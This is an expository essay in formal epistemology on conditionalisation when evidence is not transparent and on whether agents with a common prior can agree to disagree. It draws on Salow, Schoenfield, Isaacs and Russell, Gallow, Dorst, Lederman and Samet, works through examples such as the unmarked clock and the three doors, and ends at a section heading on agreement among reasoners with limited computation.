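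The philosopher Bernhard Salow used this to construct a method of self-deception. Suppose Ana's credence that she is popular is 1/3. She asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and put it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows her an empty cup, either cup 1 or cup 3. If Ana conditionalises only on the fact that this cup is empty, her credence that she is popular rises to 1/2, whether or not she is. Each repetition doubles the odds, so her credence then rises to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Salow concludes that no rational agent's evidence is like this. Gallow agrees that the procedure is irrational, but thinks the fault may lie with conditionalising.

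### What the standard arguments assume

Evidence is transparent if it always settles what one's total evidence is. In that case the possible bodies of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Door 1 is empty" and "door 3 is empty" don't form a partition, because both are true if the prize is behind door 2.

Those who think evidence is always transparent can say that Ana must have learned more than she seems to have. Being certain that door 1 is empty is a different state of mind from being certain that door 3 is empty. If she can tell which state she is in, she can tell which door the host opened. Their opponents, called *externalists* in this debate, think people can be wrong or unsure about their own states of mind, as they can about anything else.

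The best-known arguments for conditionalising don't help externalists, as Zendejas Medina (2023) explains in *Just as Planned*. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published one of them in 2006. Their agent chooses in advance which credences to adopt in response to each possible body of evidence, and wants the lowest expected inaccuracy. The most accurate plan of all would be to believe whatever is true, but nobody can carry it out, so they consider only plans that treat states alike when the agent has the same evidence in them. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

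1. The agent adopts the same credences in every state in which it learns E.
2. How accurate those credences are expected to be depends only on those states, so the agent can choose the best response to each body of evidence separately.
3. On any standard measure of accuracy, the best credences for a group of states are the prior credences given that the actual state is in the group.
4. If evidence is transparent, the states in which the agent learns E are exactly those in which E is true. The best response to learning E is therefore to conditionalise on E.

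The fourth step fails if Ana's evidence is only that a door is empty. If the prize is behind door 3, she always learns that door 1 is empty, but if it is behind door 2, she learns this only half the time. Her most accurate credence that the prize is behind door 2 is therefore 1/3. Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that, in general, the rule with the greatest expected accuracy among those that depend only on the agent's evidence is to conditionalise on the proposition that one's total evidence is E.

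David Lewis argued that agents who plan to update in any way other than conditionalising will accept a series of bets that can lose them money and can't win them any, and that agents who plan to conditionalise won't. The second claim requires transparency. Suppose Ana plans to conditionalise only on the fact that a particular door is empty. Before the host opens a door, she sells a bookmaker a ticket for $20 that obliges her to pay $60 if the prize is behind door 2. After the host opens one, her credence in door 2 is 1/2, so she is willing to buy the ticket back for $30, which loses her $10 wherever the prize is. Matthias Hild showed in 1998 that, without transparency, the way to avoid such losses is to follow the rule that Schoenfield later found to be the most accurate.

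An agent that uses Schoenfield's rule always becomes certain what its evidence is, but externalists say a rational agent may be unable to do this. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds a similar conflict for the rule that keeps one initial prior and conditionalises it on one's total evidence at each moment. Any accuracy argument for that rule must assume that, whatever one has observed, it is rational to be certain that one's evidence contains only truths and that one has perfect introspective access to it.

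### The unmarked clock

Williamson's best-known case against transparency is a clock face with no markings and a single pointer. In a simple version, the pointer has twelve possible positions, and Ana thinks them equally likely before she glances at it from across a room. Her eyesight lets her rule out every position more than one step from the true one, and nothing else:

> Pointer at 3: her evidence is {2, 3, 4}
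>
> Pointer at 4: her evidence is {3, 4, 5}
>
> Pointer at 5: her evidence is {4, 5, 6}

If the pointer is at 3, Ana's evidence leaves open that it is at 4, where her evidence would have been different. So her evidence doesn't settle what her evidence is. The example also violates positive introspection, the principle that if something is part of one's evidence, so is the fact that it is part of one's evidence. When the pointer is at 3, Ana's evidence includes the fact that it isn't at 5. But her evidence leaves open that the pointer is at 4, and if it were, her evidence wouldn't include that fact.

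Careful reflection can't help Ana, because if she could tell that her evidence was {2, 3, 4}, she could work out that the pointer was at 3, and her eyesight would in effect be perfect. Gallow reports that Salow and Robert Stalnaker reject the example, keeping positive introspection and denying that Ana could have the evidence about the limits of her own eyesight that the argument needs.

Conditionalising on the three positions has a strange result: an agent who follows the rule perfectly will always favour the wrong answer about whether the pointer is at an odd or an even number. The agent could also know this in advance. Suppose the pointer is at 3. Two of the three positions left open to Ana are even, so her credence in "even" should be 2/3. If the pointer is at 4, her credence in "odd" should be 2/3.

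Schoenfield's rule avoids this. "My evidence is {2, 3, 4}" is true only when the pointer is at 3, so an agent who conditionalises on it becomes certain that the pointer is at 3. The rule is perfectly accurate here because following it amounts to knowing the hour. For someone with Ana's eyesight, the rule is no more useful as advice than "believe whatever is true".

### Planning to follow a rule

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) propose judging a rule by how accurate an agent can expect to be if she *plans* to follow it, allowing for the ways the plan may go wrong. Limiting Ana to rules she is sure to carry out correctly would be too strict. When the pointer is at 2 or 4, she might mistakenly do what a rule requires at 3, so a rule she couldn't get wrong would have to require the same credences at all three positions. The same reasoning applies to their neighbours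 and so on round the dial, which leaves only rules that prescribe the same credences wherever the pointer is.

In their model, Ana makes a guess about the pointer and adopts the credences that she planned for that position. If the pointer is at *n*, she is equally likely to guess *n* − 1, *n* or *n* + 1. The table shows the expected inaccuracy of three rules, adding up the squared distances from the truth for her credences in the twelve positions:

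| Rule | If she follows it exactly | If she plans to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Be certain of the true position (Schoenfield's rule) | 0 | 1.33 |
| Conditionalise on the three positions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Never update | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Planning to follow Schoenfield's rule is worse for Ana than not looking at the clock, because two times out of three she ends up certain of the wrong position. Isaacs and Russell prove that the best plan is to conditionalise on the three positions. When she guesses 4, the pointer is equally likely to be at 3, 4 or 5, and this plan gives each of those positions a credence of 1/3.

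Her mistakes also solve the problem about odd and even numbers. Her credence in "even" is 2/3 only when she has guessed an odd number, and two of the three positions that could have led to that guess are even. So when her credence in "even" is 2/3, the position is even two times out of three.

This defence of conditionalising depends on the guesses being evenly spread. Suppose that Ana guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time and is one step out in each direction 10 per cent of the time. After guessing 4, she should have a credence of 0.8 in 4 and 0.1 in each neighbour. She could not reach those credences by conditionalising on any set of positions, because positions in the set that were equally likely before would stay equally likely.

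### The old friend and the stranger

In Isaacs and Russell's other main case, someone is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is the friend, the person waiting always recognises them. If it is the stranger, the person waiting can't tell, and is equally likely to react as they would to the friend or as they would to a stranger. Introspection doesn't help, because when the feeling is unclear, it is as hard to identify as the face.

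The evidence seems stronger when the friend walks in. On Williamson's view, for example, the person waiting would know that it was the friend, so their credence that it is the friend should be 1. If a stranger walks in, their evidence leaves both possibilities open, so that credence should stay at 1/2.

Planning to update this way turns out badly. There are three possible outcomes:

| Who comes in | Guess | Probability | Credence in "friend" on the natural plan | Credence in "friend" on the best plan |
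|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stranger | Friend | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

On the natural plan, the person waiting becomes certain of something false a quarter of the time. If inaccuracy is squared distance from the truth, this plan's expected inaccuracy is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from ignoring whoever came in. The best plan, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.17, is to have a credence of 2/3 in "friend" if the friend comes in, and to be certain that it is a stranger if a stranger does. The 2/3 comes from the first two rows, because a guess of "friend" is twice as likely to be right as wrong.

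Contrary to what one might expect, the best plan calls for certainty when the person waiting finds it hard to tell who has come in, and for doubt when recognition is easy. In the second case, it raises the credence in "friend" from 1/2 to 2/3 without making anything certain, so it isn't a plan to conditionalise on any proposition about who came in.

One might object that the guess is the real evidence, since conditionalising on "I guessed that it was my friend" gives exactly 2/3. Isaacs and Russell answer that their model assigns no credences to propositions about guesses, and that a guess need not be a real psychological event. It can be a way to calculate which credences an agent is likely to end up with, much like the imaginary propositions Schwarz uses for an agent with an unreliable sensor.

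### Other rules for fallible agents

Gallow reaches similar results by a different route. He compares updating to standing in a room with a television screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, which stands for what experience teaches, and each button sets the agent's credences in a particular way. The agent tries to press the button that matches the screen, but its hands shake and it sometimes presses a neighbouring one, so a slip from button 1 can land on button 2 or button 4. If pressing a button made it certain of the corresponding number, it would sometimes become certain of a falsehood. Gallow's rule makes the credences set by each button reflect what the screen probably showed, given that the agent pressed that button. For the update that matches e, the rule is

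> new Cr(H) = the sum, over each f that experience might teach, of Cr(H | experience taught f) × Cr(experience taught f | the agent makes update e).

Gallow proves that this rule has the greatest expected accuracy for agents who may press the wrong button. If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of pressing the right one, the rule gives the same 0.8 and 0.1 as above. When mistakes are possible between every pair of alternatives, the result looks like Jeffrey conditionalisation, and the new credences come from the agent's view of its own reliability. An agent certain of never making a mistake will follow Schoenfield's rule.

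Gallow takes for granted a list of propositions that experience might teach, and his agent always ends up with the credences it planned for one of them. Isaacs and Russell instead start with the agent's dispositions and ask whether anything in the model behaves like evidence, so they can consider agents who end up with credences they never planned to have.

In one of their examples, a woman's brother hopes to get into a music school. His chance is 90 per cent if he wins a competition and 10 per cent if he loses. Whenever she aims for a credence of 0.8 or more that he will get in, she becomes certain, and whenever she aims for something between 0.2 and 0.8, she ends up at 0.5. If he wins and inaccuracy is measured by squared distance, she should aim high, because her expected inaccuracy is 0.1 if she becomes certain and 0.25 if she stays at 0.5. On a logarithmic measure, certainty in a falsehood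 is infinitely inaccurate, so she should never risk becoming certain. The best plan therefore depends on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than to be unsure, whereas in the clock and café cases all the standard measures favour the same plan.

In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis also distinguishes following a rule from adopting it, and agrees that Schoenfield's theorem concerns only following. But she argues that externalists still have a problem. Her argument uses a rule that requires an agent to conditionalise on "my evidence is E, and I have identified it correctly". An agent certain that it will identify its evidence correctly would expect this rule to be more accurate than conditionalising on E, whenever the two differ. Expected accuracy changes smoothly as that certainty weakens, so an agent who is confident enough, but not certain, will still prefer this rule.

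In the clock example, Schultheis's rule makes Ana certain of whichever position she guesses. If she guesses correctly with probability *x*, her expected inaccuracy is 2(1 − *x*), while conditionalising on three positions always gives 0.67. Schultheis's rule is therefore better when *x* is greater than 2/3, and Schultheis notes that in some models of the clock it is better whenever *x* is over 50 per cent. So Isaacs and Russell's defence of conditionalising on the three positions covers only some fallible agents, and it gets weaker as an agent's eyesight improves.

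Schultheis doesn't claim that her rule is best. When *x* is 0.8, its expected inaccuracy is 0.40, but spreading credence in the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 lowers this to 0.34. But she doubts that anyone has shown such a rule to be best for fallible agents. The proof assumes that the agent can condition on its own guess without error, and externalists should think that people can be wrong about their guesses too.

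This objection works against an agent that has to identify its guess before updating. It less clearly works against Gallow's agent, whose credences change as soon as it presses a button, even if it doesn't know which one it pressed. If further mistakes can happen between pressing the button and the change in credences, the agent needs a more complicated model of how its plans go wrong. The method of comparing plans still applies, but there may be no simple rule that is best.

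### Whether an ideal agent can be unsure of its evidence

All these rules are for agents who might not do what they planned. An idealised superintelligent agent might see the clock poorly but never make a mistake in carrying out a plan. On Gallow's rule, such an agent would always be certain what its evidence was. Zendejas Medina thinks this is wrong, because evidence can leave an agent unsure what its evidence is, just as it can leave the agent unsure about anything else.

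His defence of conditionalising relies on the claim that a rational agent has to carry out a plan when, and only when, she has learned that its condition is true. Suppose a poker player's best plan is to raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other players' cards and has good reason to think that she is losing. She isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that she has the best hand. Likewise, with the pointer at 3, Ana has learned that it is at 2, 3 or 4, but not that this is her evidence. She must therefore carry out her best plan for "the pointer is at 2, 3 or 4", but needn't carry out her best plan for "my evidence is that the pointer is at 2, 3 or 4".

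Hild and Schoenfield's arguments identify the best plan of the second sort, so on this view they don't establish what Ana should believe. Zendejas Medina supports his alternative with two principles. First, if what an agent learns doesn't rule out any case in which E is true, it gives the agent no reason to change its plans for E. Second, if an agent's evidence entails E, the agent should carry out its best plan for E. For example, someone who decided yesterday to wear a raincoat if it rained can't justify taking an umbrella instead merely by saying that it is raining.

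He then shows, without assuming transparency, that the plan for E with the highest expected accuracy given E is to conditionalise on E. His second argument doesn't assume transparency either, and it uses bets instead of assuming that beliefs should aim at accuracy. If an agent's new credence in some proposition differs from its old credence given E, there is a bet that it will consider fair after learning E, even though its plan for E required it to accept the bet or required it to decline.

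The drawback is that Ana can still lose $10 to the bookmaker. If her total evidence is only that door 1 is empty, her best plan for "door 1 is empty" gives door 2 a credence of 1/2, because the plan covers every case in which door 1 is empty, including those in which the host would have opened door 3. On Zendejas Medina's view, Ana can lose the money without being irrational, since the plan that would have prevented the loss depended on a fact she never learned. Someone who cannot accept the sure loss can agree with him about plans and still conclude, with Salow, that a rational agent could never have such evidence.

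### When more evidence is worth having

An agent that conditionalises never expects to make worse decisions by getting transparent evidence that costs nothing. If the agent may be unsure what its evidence is, however, it might expect this, and so have reason not to want more evidence. Suppose Ana can buy a ticket for $25 that pays $60 if the prize is behind door 2. Before the host opens a door, she values the ticket at $20 and declines. If her credence that the prize is behind door 2 then rises to 1/2, she values the ticket at $30 and buys it. Judged by her original credences, this costs her $5 on average, so she would do better not to watch the host open a door.

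The philosopher Kevin Dorst proposes a condition that separates harmful cases like this one from harmless ones. He calls it *Trust*. In its simplest form, it requires that for any proposition H and any number *t*,

> Cr(H | the new credence in H will be at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

The general form replaces credences with estimates of any quantity. An agent's present estimate of the quantity should be at least *t* on the supposition that its new estimate will be at least *t*.

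To see why this helps, suppose there are two options, and let the quantity be how much better the first is than the second. The agent will choose the first option when its new estimate of this quantity is at least 0. By Trust, it already expects the first option to be at least as good in those cases, so it expects to do no worse than if it always took the second. The same reasoning with the options swapped shows that it expects to do no worse than if it always took the first. Dorst argues that Trust is exactly what an agent needs to prefer making any decision with the new evidence.

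Conditionalising only on the fact that a door is empty violates Trust. Ana is certain that her new credence in door 2 will be at least 1/2, so supposing this doesn't change her present credence of 1/3. Following the three-position rule exactly is a worse violation. If Ana supposes that she will have a credence of 2/3 in "even", she can infer that the pointer is at an odd number, so her credence in "even" on that supposition is 0.

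But Trust doesn't require transparency. Someone might manage to become certain of "friend" when the friend walks in and stay at 1/2 when the stranger does. In the second case, their evidence leaves open that it is the friend, so that evidence doesn't settle what their evidence is. Yet they become certain of "friend" only when it is true. If someone offers them a $40 ticket that pays $60 if it is the friend, they will buy it only when it is sure to win.

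Gallow would object to this person's way of updating because he thinks a rational agent should never expect its credence in anything to rise, and this person's credence in "friend" rises from 1/2 to an average of 3/4. That principle is stronger than the ban on guaranteed self-deception that motivates it. Here the credence rises only when "friend" is true, and the rise never leads the person to a worse decision, so it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

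Trust concerns the credences an agent will actually have, so it can fail when a plan goes wrong. Isaacs and Russell's café-goer, who can't always carry out the natural plan, would be wrong a third of the time when certain of "friend". If the café-goer planned to have credence 2/3 in "friend" instead, they would be right two times out of three when they had it, and Trust would hold. Trust also holds for all the best plans in Isaacs and Russell's models with guesses, because these plans match the agent's credences to how often each guess is right.

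### Reliable responses as evidence

Isaacs and Russell's approach also suggests an answer to the question of what makes a proposition evident. They start with a set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and prove that in their models with guesses the best plan is to conditionalise on the true one if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The agent's guess always falls within the true alternative.
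2. Nothing else affects the guess. Within each alternative, the chance of making any particular guess is the same whatever else is true.

When both conditions hold, the alternatives play the role of evidence in standard Bayesian theory. Suppose Ana always takes a toss to be heads when it lands heads and tails when it lands tails, and whether the coin is biased makes no further difference to how she sees the toss. She should then plan to conditionalise on "The toss landed heads". It doesn't matter whether this proposition describes her experience or the coin.

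Ben, whose screen froze on a picture of heads, fails the first condition because he would have guessed heads either way. The person who draws a green jelly bean and notices its shade fails the second, because their response depends on the shade as well as on whether the bean is green. In the clock example, Ana can mistake any position for the next one, so no way of dividing up the dial meets the first condition. If the guesses are evenly spread, she should still plan to conditionalise on three positions.

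Real eyes and instruments probably never meet either condition perfectly. If Ana misreads one toss in a hundred and starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads, her best plan is to have a credence of 0.99 in heads when she seems to see heads. Treating the result as certain is an approximation that is harmless for most purposes, but not for a bet at a million to one. On this account, a proposition comes closer to being evidence the more reliably an agent's beliefs respond to it.

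An agent's best plan depends on how reliable it expects its senses to be, and that expectation depends on its prior. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally good eyes, but Ana thinks such eyes misread one coin toss in a hundred and Ben thinks they misread one in five. After the same glance at the same coin, her best plan gives heads a credence of 0.99 and his gives 0.80. Agents with different priors about their own senses can therefore disagree about how evident the toss is, as well as about what it supports.

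## How the structure of evidence decides whether agreement follows

Aumann proved his agreement theorem for agents with transparent evidence. If externalists are right that rational agents' evidence isn't always transparent, two agents with a common prior may be able to keep different credences even when those credences are common knowledge. This matters for one argument against Uniqueness, which uses the theorem as a premise.

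### The argument from agreement

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, sets out the argument in order to answer it:

1. If Uniqueness is true, there is one rational prior, and fully rational agents get their credences by conditionalising it on their evidence.
2. According to Aumann's theorem, agents with the same prior can't have different credences that are common knowledge.
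3. Scientists who have argued with each other for decades have common knowledge of each other's opinions, and so do jurors at the end of a long trial. They often still disagree.
4. So either these people are irrational or Uniqueness is false.

The theorem covers agents with different evidence, so the usual reply that real people never share their total evidence doesn't answer the argument. The argument also affects some people who reject Uniqueness. A subjective Bayesian may think that physicists with similar training share a prior about physics, even if people in general share no prior. If the argument is sound, any two of these physicists who knowingly and rationally disagree must have different priors.

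A defender of Uniqueness could accept that the scientists and jurors are irrational, but then it is unclear who would count as rational. The defender could also deny that the scientists and jurors have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Lederman finds this more promising, but sets it aside because many researchers think common knowledge is widespread. He instead attacks the second step, which leaves out several conditions that Aumann's proof needs.

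### A disagreement that announcements can't end

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door 1, 2 or 3, and Ana picks door 3. The host opens an empty door from the other two, and opens door 2 if both are empty. Ana's total evidence is only that a particular door is empty. Ben sees nothing. If the states are the possible positions of the prize, their credences that it is behind door 3 are:

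| State | Ana's evidence | Ana's credence | Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Ana and Ben have the same prior, both conditionalise, and Ana's evidence is true in every state. Neither person's credence varies from state to state, so both credences are common knowledge in the strictest sense. Yet Ana and Ben disagree, and neither would learn anything from hearing the other's credence announced.

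Positive introspection fails only in state 2. In states 1 and 3, Ana's evidence leaves open only states in which she would have that same evidence. In state 2, her evidence rules out state 1 but leaves open state 3, where her evidence would not rule out state 1. So in state 2 her evidence includes the fact that the prize isn't behind door 1, but not the fact that her evidence includes this.

Aumann's proof fails here because it averages an agent's credences over cells that don't overlap, and Ana's two possible bodies of evidence overlap in state 3. Each gives that state a probability of 1/2, but together they cover all three states, and the prior probability of state 3 is only 1/3. If Ana's evidence included which door the host had opened, her possible bodies of evidence wouldn't overlap. The host opens door 1 only in state 2, so in that state she would know that the prize was behind door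 2. Her credence that it was behind door 3 would then be 0 in state 2 and 1/2 otherwise, and Ben wouldn't know which credence she had.

If the actual state is 1, Ana's evidence satisfies positive introspection, but she and Ben still disagree, because Ben can't rule out state 2. So positive introspection can hold in fact without the theorem applying.

### Four assumptions about common knowledge

Whatever holds in every state of a model is automatically common knowledge among the agents in it. An economist who gives Ana and Ben the same prior in every state therefore assumes that they have common knowledge of what their prior is, perhaps without meaning to. Uniqueness implies only that rational agents in fact have the same prior. Lederman finds four assumptions of this sort in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge:

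1. what the common prior is,
2. that everyone conditionalises,
3. that everyone's evidence satisfies positive introspection, and
4. that everyone's evidence is true.

He then builds models in which one of these assumptions fails, even though in the actual state both agents have the same prior, conditionalise, and have true evidence that satisfies positive introspection. Ana and Ben can stand in for his agents.

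Agents who share a prior can have common knowledge of their credences and still disagree, if they lack common knowledge that they share the prior. Suppose there are six states, numbered 1 to 6, and the proposition is that the state's number is even. Ana learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Her prior is uniform, so her credence is always 1/2. Ben learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states he has Ana's prior, so his credence is 1/3. In the last three his prior gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9, so his credence is (1/9 + 1/9) / (6/9), which is also 1/3. If the actual state is 1, they have the same prior, but Ben can't rule out state 3. In state 3, Ana couldn't rule out state 4, where their priors differ. In another of Lederman's models, the agents have common knowledge that they share a prior and lack only common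 knowledge of which prior it is. They still disagree, with credences of 2/3 and 1/2.

Lederman argues that rational agents might not know what the one rational prior is, even though one might think they could work it out without any evidence. He says it may depend on physical facts, such as facts about chances. Even if it doesn't, a rational agent might be unsure about it, as mathematicians are about unproved conjectures. He isn't certain whether the rational prior gives a probability below 0.5 to the hypothesis that spacetime is supersymmetric, and he thinks anyone who is certain either way is overconfident.

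The model for conditionalising also has six equally likely states. Ana learns whether the state is one of the first three, and Ben learns whether it is one of the first two. The proposition H is true in states 1 and 6, so Ana's credence in H is always 1/3. In the first two states, Ben conditionalises and has a credence of 1/2. In the other four, conditionalising would give him 1/4, but he would mistakenly arrive at 1/2 anyway. If the actual state is 1, neither has made a mistake, but the disagreement lasts because Ana can't rule out state 3, where Ben would have made one. Lederman concedes that this model is less useful to defenders of Uniqueness, because agents who have common knowledge that they are rational in the relevant sense also have common knowledge that they conditionalise.

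The model for positive introspection resembles the unmarked clock. Experimenters roll an eight-sided die to choose what to show Ana from a distance, and she can't detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres in height or width. Six sides stand for rectangles, two middling and four extreme:

> Middling: 10.5 × 10.5 and 11 × 10.5
>
> Extreme: 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11

If she sees an extreme rectangle, her evidence leaves open that one and the middling one closest to it. If she sees a middling one, her evidence leaves open both middling ones and the two extreme ones closest to the one she sees. Either way, her credence in "extreme" is 1/2. If the die lands on either of its last two sides, the experimenters show her the 10 × 10 or the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle and tell her on a card that it is one of these two. Her credence is again 1/2, and this time her evidence satisfies positive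 introspection. Ben sees nothing, so his credence is 5/8. If the experimenters did in fact show her the card, the trouble arises only because Ben can't rule out the other outcomes. Those outcomes needn't be real possibilities. It would be enough for Ben to consider positive introspection a question for psychologists and be undecided about it.

Two states are enough to show how agreement can fail if evidence can be false. Ana is certain of the second state whichever is actual, while Ben leaves both open and thinks them equally likely. If the second is actual, nobody believes anything false, but Ana has a credence of 1 in it and Ben has 1/2. Lederman thinks this may be the most intuitive of his cases, because people very often think that others might be mistaken. But the gap between their credences equals Ben's credence that Ana is wrong. If that were only 0.01, their credences would be 1 and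 0.99. A big disagreement of this sort therefore requires serious doubt about the other person's evidence, and scientists who respect each other may not have that much doubt.

These models show that the argument from agreement is invalid as it stands. They don't show that most disagreements among scientists arise in these ways, and Lederman says that his finite examples of uncertainty about priors and updating feel artificial. But an opponent of Uniqueness has to argue that the scientists and jurors satisfy all four assumptions, which is much harder than arguing that they know each other's opinions.

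### What survives without transparency

Agreement can follow even when agents' evidence isn't fully transparent to them. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proves that agents with a common prior can't agree to disagree if, in every state, their evidence is true and satisfies positive introspection. Their evidence doesn't have to satisfy negative introspection, which requires that whenever something isn't part of an agent's evidence, the agent's evidence includes the fact that it isn't.

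*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, written in 1989) gives an example of evidence that lacks only negative introspection. If the ozone layer is decaying, it emits gamma rays, and surprised scientists work out the cause. If it isn't decaying, there are no rays, but the scientists never thought to look for any, so they don't notice the absence and leave both possibilities open. In that case they don't know that the layer is decaying. They also don't know that they don't know it, since for all they know it is decaying and they have found out.

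Positive introspection helps because it restricts how bodies of evidence can overlap. Suppose Ana's credence in H is *a* in every state, and two of her possible bodies of evidence overlap. In any state in the overlap, her evidence must lie inside both. The overlap is therefore made up of possible bodies of evidence, and the probability of H given the overlap is also *a*. Counting the overlap twice then doesn't change the average, because every value being averaged is *a*. In the three-door case, by contrast, the overlap is state 3 alone, where the probability that the prize is behind door 3 is 1, not 1/2.

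Samet also shows that true evidence isn't necessary for agreement if positive introspection holds, everyone's evidence always leaves some state open, and the common prior gives probability 0 to every state in which someone thinks they know something false. In the two-state model, such a prior would make Ben certain of the second state too. Hellman's *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) proves a related result about betting. Agents who may have false beliefs can't commonly believe that they all expect to gain from the same bet if they have a suitably defined common prior and a suitable form of common belief that their beliefs are true.

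Samet's theorem rules out less disagreement than it seems to, as another example from Geanakoplos shows. Three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, have prior probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Ana's evidence is {a, b} in state *a*, {b} in state *b* and {b, c} in state *c*, so it is always true and satisfies positive introspection. Her credence in *b* is 3/5, 1 and 3/5 respectively. Ben has no evidence, so his credence in *b* is always 3/7. The theorem doesn't apply, because Ana's exact credence isn't common knowledge. But it is common knowledge that her credence is at least 3/5 and his is 3/7. She will always accept an even-money bet on *b*, he will always take the other side, and by their shared prior she loses a seventh of her stake on average. With transparent evidence this couldn't happen, because her possible credences would have to average to the prior of 3/7, so they couldn't all be at least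 3/5.

Geanakoplos proposed a weaker condition than positive introspection, which he calls *balancedness*. It requires that, for any event Ana always knows about when it happens, her possible bodies of evidence can be given weights, possibly negative, so that the weights of those containing each state add up to 1 if the state is in the event and 0 if it isn't. In the last example, weights of 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {b, c} and −1 for {b} work for the event that contains all three states. In the case with the doors, {1, 3} and {2, 3} must each have a weight of 1 to give states 1 and 2 the right totals, but then state 3 has a total of 2, so balancedness fails. Geanakoplos claimed that agents with true and balanced evidence can't agree to disagree. Lederman refuted this in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* (2014) with a five-state example. In three of the states, the evidence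 has the same pattern as in the case with the doors, but evidence that the agent would have only in the other two states makes it possible to balance the weights. A revised condition, local balancedness, restores the theorem and extends it to agents whose evidence may be false.

Opponents of Uniqueness might apply the argument to outright belief instead of credences. In an appendix, Lederman proves a theorem for any shared rule that takes agents from evidence to attitudes. The theorem again requires true evidence and positive introspection, but not negative introspection. It also requires a version of what Leonard Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. Roughly, if you would take the same attitude on learning E as on learning F, you should take it on learning only that one of them is true. Conditionalising obeys this principle, but a rule for outright belief might not. Savage supported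 the principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win an election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy it now. Lederman replies with a businessman who would bet on the election if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He doesn't know who will win, and the bookmaker charges a fee, so he shouldn't bet. It is controversial whether this example refutes the formal principle, because the two bets are on different candidates, but it shows that Savage's defence isn't enough.

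### Theories of evidence and agreement

Whether agents with a known common prior must agree therefore depends partly on what evidence is. A "yes" in the table's last column assumes that agents have common knowledge of their prior, of the fact that they conditionalise, and of the nature of their evidence.

| What evidence consists of | Always true? | Positive introspection? | Is agreement guaranteed? |
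|---|---|---|---|
| Present experiences and thoughts (Lewis, Chisholm) | yes | yes | yes |
| What the person knows (Williamson) | yes | not always | no |
| Knowledge that needs no further support (Weatherson) | yes | not always | no |
| What experience justifies, or what the person is justified in believing without inference (Comesaña, Goldman) | no | not guaranteed | no |
| Whatever the person is certain of | no | not guaranteed | no |

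Williamson can accept Uniqueness about evidential support without concluding that the scientists and jurors are irrational. He already denies positive introspection for reasons unrelated to disagreement, so his answer to the argument from agreement isn't ad hoc. Followers of Lewis and Chisholm can't give this answer. They would have to say that the scientists lack common knowledge of the prior or of each other's rationality.

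If evidence must be true, a scientist who conditionalises on a false belief has not conditionalised on her evidence, so she is not fully rational. Lederman suggests that those who hold this view call such people reasonable instead, and say that reasonable people can agree to disagree. But the argument began from the judgement that these people were rational, so this suggestion gives up part of what the reply was meant to save.

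### Whether ideal agents meet the four assumptions

An idealised superintelligent agent conditionalises whenever that is the right way to update, so idealising the agents provides one of the four facts that must be common knowledge. Two such agents also need common knowledge that both are ideal, and they can't get that by calculation, because whether the other agent is ideal is a contingent fact.

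Idealisation alone doesn't give agents a common prior, but two ideal agents will share one if Uniqueness is true and an ideal agent must have the one rational prior. If that prior can be worked out without evidence, an agent with unlimited computing power will also know what it is. Lederman's comparison with unproved conjectures doesn't apply to such an agent, which could test a conjecture about even numbers by checking all of them. But the agent could still be unsure of the prior if it depended on physical facts.

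Even an ideally rational agent can treat a falsehood as evidence. If its thermometer is broken, it may reason perfectly from a false reading, or, if false propositions can't be evidence, it may mistake that reading for evidence.

Positive introspection is the hardest to assess. Geanakoplos treats failures of transparency as errors in processing information, and writes that an agent aware of such errors would refine its evidence into a partition. In the case with the doors, Ana would notice that she has the evidence {2, 3} only in state 2, and conclude that the prize is behind door 2. This amounts to Schoenfield's rule of conditionalising on the proposition that one's total evidence is E. Agents who follow that rule always update on a partition, so the theorem applies to them if they have common knowledge of their prior and of the rule. But if Zendejas Medina is right that even an ideal agent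 may be unsure what its evidence is, Ana can be ideal and still have a credence of 1/2 in state 2.

Unlimited computing power may matter more for negative introspection. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* cites a proof about agents that are certain of the theorems of arithmetic. If such an agent has negative introspection and a program could list everything it is certain of, it will also be certain of a contradiction. An ideal agent might avoid this contradiction because no program could list its certainties. But agreement with others doesn't depend on this exception, because Samet's theorem doesn't require negative introspection.

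If two ideal agents met all four assumptions, they couldn't agree to disagree. But this wouldn't be an objection to Uniqueness, because the argument from agreement relies on examples of rational people who knowingly disagree, and nobody has an example in which two ideal agents who meet the assumptions do so.

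## Agreement among reasoners with limited computation

The agents in the theorems about agreement are certain of every logical truth from the start, a property philosophers call *logical omniscience*. No physical agent has it, however intelligent, so two real reasoners with the same prior and the same data may disagree because they have worked out different consequences.

### A distant digit of pi

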